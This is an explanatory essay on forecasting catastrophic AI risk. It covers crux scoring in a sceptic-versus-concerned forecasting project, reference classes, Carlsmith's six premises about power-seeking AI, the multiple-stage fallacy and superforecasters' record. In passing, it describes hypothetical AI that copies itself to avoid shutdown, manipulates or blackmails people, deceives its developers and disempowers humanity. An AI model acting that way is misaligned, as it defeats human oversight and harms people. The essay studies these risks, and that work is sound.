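KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*. For a yes-or-no question it equals *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), using base-10 logarithms here. The researchers preferred it to percentage points because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often meant more than a move from 15% to 18%.

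The researchers' own example is an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The divergence between her original and updated forecasts is 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second, and weighting these by 35% and 65% gives the question a score of 0.0045. A perfect question, one that told Alice for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 0.217, so the real question scores about 2% of the maximum. By the project's standards, that is a good crux.

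Many questions scored worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the results, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance of very damaging AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030. Eve's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still be 3% if the attacks happened, so the question had no value for Eve. Six questions scored zero for the median person on both sides. They included whether American economic growth would average 4% a year until 2030, whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate instrumental convergence. One concerned participant thought such a demonstration would be too easy to mean much.

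The *value of discrimination* is how much closer learning the answer to a crux would bring two people. It is their disagreement now minus their average disagreement once they know the answer, so a positive score means that they should converge and a negative one that they should move further apart. Disagreement is the sum of the divergences in both directions, KL(*p*, *q*) + KL(*q*, *p*), which equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. Since the two may disagree about how likely the crux is, the researchers pooled their odds on it by multiplying them together and taking the square root.

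### Why the best crux would close only 5% of the gap

The strongest crux was whether METR (the testing group then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut off in the real world. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the answer was expected to remove more disagreement than the answer to any other question due to be settled by 2030.

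| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Pooling the last row of the table gives a 22% chance of a positive finding. By the formula, Blake and Yael's disagreement is now 0.493, and it would rise to 0.696 after a positive finding or fall to 0.401 otherwise. The average is about 0.466, which is 5% lower than today. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a gap of 21.48 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original 22.7. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7, so answering the best available question would, on average, bring this pair closer by about one percentage point.

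The gap narrows so little partly because of how probabilities work. Coherent forecasters can't expect an answer to push their estimates in a particular direction, because they should already have made any change they expect. One sceptic realised this during the project and raised their estimate after guessing that there was a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Yael gives a 31.5% chance of a finding, and with that weighting, Yael's two possible future estimates average 22.9%, the same as the present estimate. If Blake had also said 31.5%, the average gap in percentage points would have stayed the same, and the value of discrimination could not have been positive. The average gap narrows by one point only because the pooled chance of a finding is lower than Yael's, which makes Yael more likely to end up at 19.4%.

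Learning whether something happens can close a large gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely it is but agree about what it would mean. The researchers give the example of one person who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. If the second person thought such growth fairly likely and the first thought it very unlikely, learning whether it happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement. Blake's estimate, by contrast, barely changes whatever the evaluators find, so most of the disagreement between Blake and Yael is about what would follow.

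The median sceptic took the evaluation more seriously than Blake did and would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but saw only a 1% chance of one. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned side lowering its estimates if nobody has found anything by 2030. Even then, the median concerned participant would drop only from 25% to about 23%. A sceptic's estimate has little room to move on average, since someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%.

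The 5% figure applies to only one question and one pair. Flint, another sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, while Riley, on the concerned side, gave it 55%. The same question would remove 23% of their disagreement. Several results together might reduce disagreement more than any one of them, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

People may also be unable to predict their own reactions. Given ten minutes, the median concerned participant said two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought on the same question, the median answer was 17%, lower than the median estimate if the disasters never happened. Concerned participants also tended to say new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started paying attention. Real events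 may change more minds than the 5% suggests.

### Whose opinion counts as evidence

Each side would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates.

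The researchers doubt that this is mere deference. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But few sceptics had this kind of trust in the alignment researchers. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts. This makes the question a *divergent* crux, one whose answer would on average push the two sides further apart. Riley, at 30%, would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers changed their minds but rise to about 34% if they didn't, which Riley considered more likely. Claire, the sceptic in the middle pair for this question, would stay at one in a billion either way.

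The sides also differed in what else they wanted to know. The concerned group's top questions were mostly about whether alignment research was succeeding, along with the chance of war between major powers. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would build technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI systems would be caught seeking power or swinging an election. The exact order of these questions is not very reliable. When the researchers redrew their samples at random to see how much of the ranking was due to chance, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the rest of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

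### Where they agreed

Both groups thought that by 2100 there would probably be powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. Their forecasts were also surprisingly close when a survey asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the median country's life satisfaction from about 5.7 out of 10 in 2020–2022 to below 4.

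| When AI first causes one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned group 40%. (The rows don't add up to 100% because each is a separate median.) The concerned group expected the harm to come this century if it came at all, whereas the sceptics spread the risk over the whole period. The two groups also had different harms in mind. The sceptics saw a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable before 2100, for instance through a surveillance state, twice the concerned group's figure. They put the chance of an AI deliberately causing extinction by then at about 0.02%, compared with the concerned group's 12%.

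Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the 30% and 40% are better read as attitudes than as measurements. They are still evidence that the sceptics were not complacent. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Disagreement about whether a few people would survive in remote places therefore doesn't explain the gap before 2100 either.

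The groups differed more sharply on timing than on anything else in the survey. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three sceptics said never. The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting powerful AI by 2100 but displacement only 350 years later. Even an AI that could do 95% of mental work might leave people with many less common but important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected robotics to lag behind and businesses to adopt new technology slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Others thought that AI would remain a tool, or that humans and machines would gradually merge.

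Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could get people to act for it by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, and that AI able to do research would speed up its own development. The two sides also disagreed about what goals such an AI would have. Many sceptics thought the range of possible goals was huge and that few of them would require anyone's death. The concerned group thought that, for most goals, an AI much more capable than people would compete with humanity for resources if it pursued the goal hard enough.

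The participants disagreed about both how likely very fast economic growth was and what it would mean for AI risk, so such growth would be a weaker test of their competing views than people often assume. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic's estimate was below the lowest in the concerned group. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a bad sign for the risk, eight thought it would be a good one, and four thought it would make no difference. Growth that fast might mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it well enough to use it widely.

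### A difference in worldview?

Misunderstanding and short-term predictions left most of the gap unexplained, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that much of the remainder came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, it has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

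This is the least tested of the explanations, because the researchers inferred it from what participants wrote and from how little the other explanations accounted for. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that trusting long arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned participants do it on other subjects too. If they do it only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter thought the difference might come from the positions themselves, since someone who expects the future to resemble the past can cite the past as evidence, while someone who expects a break with it has to explain why, which usually takes several steps.

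Field's survey offers some support for the idea that experts' opinions about AI are linked. Experts who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that the danger of catastrophe was exaggerated, and they wanted AGI sooner. A second group expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Professions differed most over the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. On the claim that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9.

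However, these clusters are about AI, so they can't show whether the same people would also disagree about climate policy or the chance of a war. The 2023 project's organisers listed that as a question for future research, along with whether people who trust theoretical arguments more tend to forecast better or worse.

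## How do base rates and chains of argument lead to such different numbers?

In the 2023 project, the sceptics relied on the historical record, while the concerned participants were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. A forecaster who works from history finds a set of similar past cases (a reference class), works out how often the event happened in it (the base rate), and adjusts that frequency for anything unusual about the present case. A forecaster who works from a causal account asks how the event would come about, gives each step a probability and multiplies them. If several routes lead to the same outcome, the forecaster adds their probabilities, counting any overlap only once.

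Base rates work well when suitable records exist. Astral Codex Ten used several centuries of plagues to calculate a base rate of about 20% for a major one by 2100. Medicine has improved since most of those plagues, and forecasts in the 2022 tournament were lower, at 8% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters. That difference was modest by the tournament's standards. The two groups disagreed much more about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe.

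### Which past cases count?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) gathered past cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. For each kind of case, he worked out the implied chance that such AI causes human extinction within 50 years.

| Past cases | Average rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.056% |
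| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Species that met a newly capable species | 6.7% | 67% |

The average in the last row is more than a thousand times the average in the first, and it depends on which species are counted alongside humans. Humans are the obvious example of a newly capable species, and about half the species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the other seven never drove anything to extinction. Dividing the 50% by eight gives about 6% per ape species, and dividing it by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.1%. Someone who accepts the comparison between AI and a cleverer species could therefore arrive at anything from 0.1% to 50%.

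In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, gives two reasons for caution about comparing humans' power over chimpanzees with AI's potential power over humans. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans turned out.

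The figure for inventions depends just as much on how one counts. When something has never happened in *n* trials, one common rule puts its probability at 0.5/(*n* + 1). If we sort history's threatening inventions into seven broad categories, none of which ended humanity, the rule gives 6%. If we count 80 separate inventions, it gives 0.6%. Those results are close to the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range, so the estimate depends heavily on choices such as whether to count the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as one invention or two. Survival so far also doesn't rule out high risks. Even if each of the seven categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 3% chance of surviving them all.

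The same rule gives a far smaller number if each trial is a century. Our species has survived at least 2,000 centuries, which implies an extinction risk of 0.025% per century, but none of those centuries contained advanced AI. Another popular reference class is predictions of the end of the world, all of which have failed. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because survivors would see only failed predictions of extinction however large the risk had been.

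Some sceptics in 2022 used a different reference class, technologies that people had oversold. Peter McCluskey recalled them pointing to the internet, which had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted. He could also see how someone who followed AI through headlines would notice 75 years of hype in which it always seemed about 30 years away. This class is relevant to whether AI will become powerful, but much less to what would happen afterwards. Both groups now think AGI will probably arrive this century, so the class can't explain much of their remaining disagreement.

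No rule identifies the right reference class for AI. Narrowing the class makes its cases more like AI but leaves fewer of them, and the narrowest class, machines more capable than people, has none. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped to lead the research on the first superforecasters, has defended using reference classes even for events that look unique. His example was whether Greece would leave the euro. In 2015 no country had ever done so, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and reply that extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. They think we can't learn anything from extinct animals or industrial revolutions about whether anyone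 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

"Nothing" seems too strong. Freitas-Groff considers a similar complaint, that the exercise turns into "reference-class tennis", with each side citing its favourite example. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which ones a given number relies on. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has to treat AI rather like an asteroid, while someone who puts it at 50% has to treat it like the arrival of humans. Each can then defend that comparison.

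Averaging doesn't solve the problem, though. Freitas-Groff's overall arithmetic mean for extinction within 50 years is 3.75%. His geometric mean for the same cases, which averages the odds on a logarithmic scale so that a few high figures can't dominate, is 0.03%. His figures assume that superhuman AI arrives, so they don't match the 2022 question exactly, but the arithmetic mean is a little above the AI experts' median and the geometric mean is less than a tenth of the superforecasters'.

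### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used a causal account to make his own estimate of the probability that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined such a catastrophe loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity, so people might survive it. He split the account into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

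Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to assign probabilities to the same premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their last revisions in May 2023. Carlsmith reports their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The "so far" columns below multiply each probability by all those above it.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | So far | Superforecasters, 2023 | So far |
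|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what having power would let it do | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
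| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They saw a 42% chance that people would be able and eager to build powerful AI and would find safe systems much harder to make, which is twice his figure. The two were still close on whether such systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. Most of the final gap comes from the last two premises. Multiplying the superforecasters' first three answers by Carlsmith's last three gives 10%, double his original estimate, while multiplying his first three by their last three gives 0.1%.

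Carlsmith thinks the sixth premise is largely a matter of ethics, since it depends on how good or bad a world run by machines would be, so it isn't really a forecast. Leaving it out shrinks the gap from a factor of about 25 to a factor of ten, almost all of which comes from the fifth premise. Carlsmith thought a trillion dollars of damage might well lead to humanity losing control for good, while the superforecasters thought it very probably would not.

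### How small differences grow

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce a revision that large. Raising his first five probabilities from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% would double the product. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

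The gap between AI experts and superforecasters in 2022 could have come from moderate disagreements over each step of an argument. Someone who gives each of six steps a 56% chance ends up at about 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction. Someone who gives each step 40% ends up at about 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. Neither would find the other's estimate for any single step outlandish. Even if they came to agree completely on one step, their final estimates would still be more than five times apart.

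This fragility is one reason to distrust long arguments about the future. Carlsmith had another, that his story seemed like "a very specific way things could go". He felt that such visions generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Plainer forecasts, such as a bigger economy or a hotter climate, seemed to him more reliable. This is itself an argument from a base rate, but it rests on an impression rather than a count, and it has the usual problem of deciding which past visions to include. Still, it gives people who find each step convincing a reason to doubt the whole argument, and Carlsmith tried to allow for it in his numbers.

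### The multiple-stage fallacy

The opposite complaint is that splitting an event into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump needed to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

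Yudkowsky describes three mistakes. The first is failing to update on the earlier steps. Once Trump had won four stages, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had pictured in August, and people find it hard to imagine how much a series of surprises would change their minds. The second is treating a step as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump collected so many delegates that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place. The third is favouring middling probabilities. Few people will say 95% about anything uncertain, so each extra step lowers the product of the probabilities, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding steps.

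A made-up example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a fragile world, where each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, or a sturdy one, where each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true figure is 27%, because all six steps would happen more than half the time in a fragile world. The first step happening would be a strong sign that the world is fragile, so the correct probability for each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, is 50% for the first, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for the rest.

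Multiplying conditional probabilities is a sound method, and the word "fallacy" properly applies only to doing it badly. Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way, but he gives only a couple of examples and no count of how often the method has failed. Someone quoted beneath his post, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time. Carlsmith adds that forecasting the conclusion directly is also risky, because a single question can hide how many things have to happen.

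The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises show some sign of the bias. Their medians multiply to 0.2%, but when they estimated the overall probability directly, the median was 1%, five times higher. Part of this gap may come from the arithmetic, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of each person's own product. Still, 1% is the better figure for what these superforecasters believed. When asked about a longer period and told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200.

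*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a more extreme case. It lists many steps on the way to AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, argues that none is guaranteed, and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.4%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, which avoids the crudest version of the error. But by spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047, if it came before 2100. Although that survey set a lower bar for AGI, its median is hard to reconcile with a 0.4% chance by 2043.

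The number of steps also depends partly on wording. Astral Codex Ten breaks extinction from AI into three steps: people build human-level AI, the AI wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. The post notes that if the second step is about the first AI *capable* of killing everyone, the third is certain by definition.

### One route or many

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the whole risk only if a catastrophe requires every step. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity or deploy one by accident. He guessed that such cases added a percentage point or two. He left out catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm, which any estimate of the total risk from AI should include.

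A single step in an argument can also cover several routes to the same outcome. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI could overtake humans at science and engineering through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that one would be enough. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

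Nate Soares, also of MIRI, reverses the chain in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that survival requires a long series of successes. Somebody has to have a workable plan for using AGI safely and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure without letting the technology leak. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

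Soares anticipates the objection that his argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy, with survival as the unlikely event. He concedes that his steps are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities. He says they all depend on humanity's competence, and he cites the American government's response to Covid as a reason to think poorly of it. His estimate therefore rests less on the length of his list than on one broad judgement about how well people handle problems. A commenter noticed that he had also assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. That assumption is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which the superforecasters put at 5%.

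The forecaster Eli Lifland made a milder version of the complaint in *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith's premises led people to think about avoiding a catastrophe, when they should think about reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Reaching that state is harder, so he suspected the framing lowered people's estimates of the risk.

Anyone can describe the same future in both ways, and the chances of disaster and survival must add up to 100%. If one list gives a 5% chance of disaster and the other gives a 5% chance of survival, at least one of the lists is faulty. Carlsmith restated his argument as a list of ways for things to go well and got about 95%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the agreement proves little.

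Adding up the risks from different routes to disaster can also mislead, because the routes are rarely independent. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that a measure against one kind of AI disaster can make another more likely. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from criminals, but it also concentrates power. A forecaster who estimates each danger without considering how people will respond to the others could overestimate or underestimate the total risk.

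### What each method leaves out

Base rates are least reliable when something new changes the conditions that produced them. Large animals had survived for millions of years before humans arrived, and a forecast based on that record would have missed the extinctions that followed. But nearly every new technology has had admirers who called it a break with the past, and a base rate can't show which of them is right. Anyone who departs from the base rate therefore needs a causal argument for doing so.

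Causal accounts are weak on unforeseen obstacles and on how society will respond. Carlsmith discusses society's response at length. After a frightening accident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or ban whole kinds of system. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, people have held back from cloning humans, and Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have expected the world to have more nuclear weapons than it does. His counterexample is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote. AI may also be harder to correct than a reactor. A system penalised for lying may learn to tell only the lies its developers won't detect.

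Carlsmith took all this into account when he gave his fourth and fifth premises 65% and 40%. The superforecasters gave them 25% and 5%, so they either expected a stronger response or thought it would be harder for AI to take over. The history Carlsmith cites fits both sets of numbers.

Neither set can include possibilities its author didn't think of. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't be used to work out how likely it is to be wrong, so they regard any allowance for that as a guess. The allowance matters most for very low estimates. Suppose a chain of steps gives 0.2%, but there is a 10% chance that the chain has missed something important, in which case the real risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.7%, more than three times the original estimate. The same allowance would lower an estimate of 90% only to about 82%. The forecaster has to supply both the 10% and the 5%,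 because neither can be derived from the chain.

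## How good are superforecasters and experts in general?

Estimating how likely an argument is to be wrong takes judgement, and people usually side with the superforecasters on AI because superforecasters have a good record. That record comes mainly from two research programmes that Philip Tetlock led or co-led, one testing political experts and the other thousands of volunteers.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

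In the 1980s, Tetlock was struck that respected analysts disagreed so deeply about where the Cold War was heading, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), so he started collecting experts' predictions and waiting to see who was right. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007), he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts, both inside and outside their own fields, and most looked one to five years ahead. A typical question, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or somewhere in between. The expert divided ten points among the three answers.

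Experts did barely better, if at all, than well-informed people from other fields. Neither group did well compared with simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Statistical models beat both groups by a wide margin.

The average expert in this study did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Tetlock rejects the common summary that the experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The "non-experts" were also highly educated, and most would have followed the news. The study therefore suggests that specialist knowledge adds little once someone knows the basics of a subject, not that knowledge is useless.

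Some experts did better than others, and they differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and explain as much as they can with it, and foxes, who know many small things, combine ideas from different sources and tolerate more uncertainty. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, but they still didn't beat the simple rules. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. Foxes also forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs, which may partly explain why expertise seemed to matter so little overall.

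Tetlock sorted people into hedgehogs and foxes by their answers to questions about how they think, so an alarming prediction about AI doesn't make someone a hedgehog. A superforecaster could be a hedgehog too, since "things usually stay the same" can be one big idea. Tetlock's finding that foxes forecast better was also weaker in the later tournament, where forecasters rated themselves as more like a fox or more like a hedgehog. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found no significant link between those ratings and accuracy, though a single question is a cruder test than Tetlock's.

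### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched the Good Judgment Project in 2011 to find out whether some people are better at prediction than others and whether practice or training helps. Their team won the IARPA tournament. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that the whole tournament had involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions by 2015.

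In the first year, the project randomly assigned its volunteers to twelve conditions, which differed in training and in how people worked together. The five most accurate people in each condition became the first 60 superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Guessing at random would have scored about 0.53 that year.

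| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when much more information was available. Similarly, over all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to a result quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

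Luck can't explain much of this. About 70% of the top 2% kept their status from one year to the next, whereas most would have dropped back to average if they had just been lucky. Mellers and colleagues also compared the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions to close. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years. People who were good at one kind of question tended to be good at others, regardless of region or time span.

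It's less clear how much of the lead came from personal talent, because superforecasters also benefited from working with one another. Among ordinary forecasters, being in a team correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.30) than intelligence or political knowledge did (0.22 each). The link with political knowledge also suggests that these generalists knew something about their subject.

Superforecasters are also far from perfect. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy test, giving every event a 50% chance scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, and an ordinary human forecast scores 62.8. Harford points out that someone would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

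### Did they beat the experts?

Many people have heard that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. A *Washington Post* column made an early version of the claim in November 2013, citing an unnamed participant in the project. The best data come from a later comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and colleagues. It covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts.

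The 34.7% in that comparison reflects how the forecasts were combined as well as who made them. The project's forecasts came from a pool of ordinary volunteers with some superforecasters among them, not from superforecasters alone. An algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100% to correct for the caution that averaging introduces. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. That market seems to have had little trading, and such markets tend to forecast worse than well-designed pools.

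The research consultancy Arb tried to separate the two. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) concluded that the volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups used a prediction market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the famous advantage therefore came from the algorithm.

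A tie is still surprising, since the analysts had secret information and the volunteers didn't. Superforecasters might have done better than a tie. The following year, the project ran a market for superforecasters alone, which was about as accurate as the winning algorithm. If that algorithm had beaten the analysts by a third, superforecasters in a market would probably have beaten them too. But the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and nobody has scored superforecasters and analysts on the same questions in the same format.

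Even a direct win over the intelligence analysts would be weak evidence about how forecasters compare with experts on a particular subject. Intelligence analysts specialise, and the tournament's questions covered the whole world. A commenter on Arb's review noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble in the analysts' market. Arb found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with real specialists. In the one it considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

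The record gives good reason to trust superforecasters over ordinary forecasters, but much less reason to trust them over specialists when both groups combine their forecasts in the same way. Arb thought specialist knowledge might matter more in a technical field such as machine learning, but gave this only a 40% probability.

### Forecasts over decades

Long-range forecasts are harder to check. Open Philanthropy notes that old ones are often too vague to score, and that even a precise one can't be checked if people stop measuring what it predicted. Tetlock collected a small set of precise ones in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to his study of experts. A few, about nuclear war, run as far as 2097, but those for up to 25 years ahead had all come due by 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports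 how those turned out.

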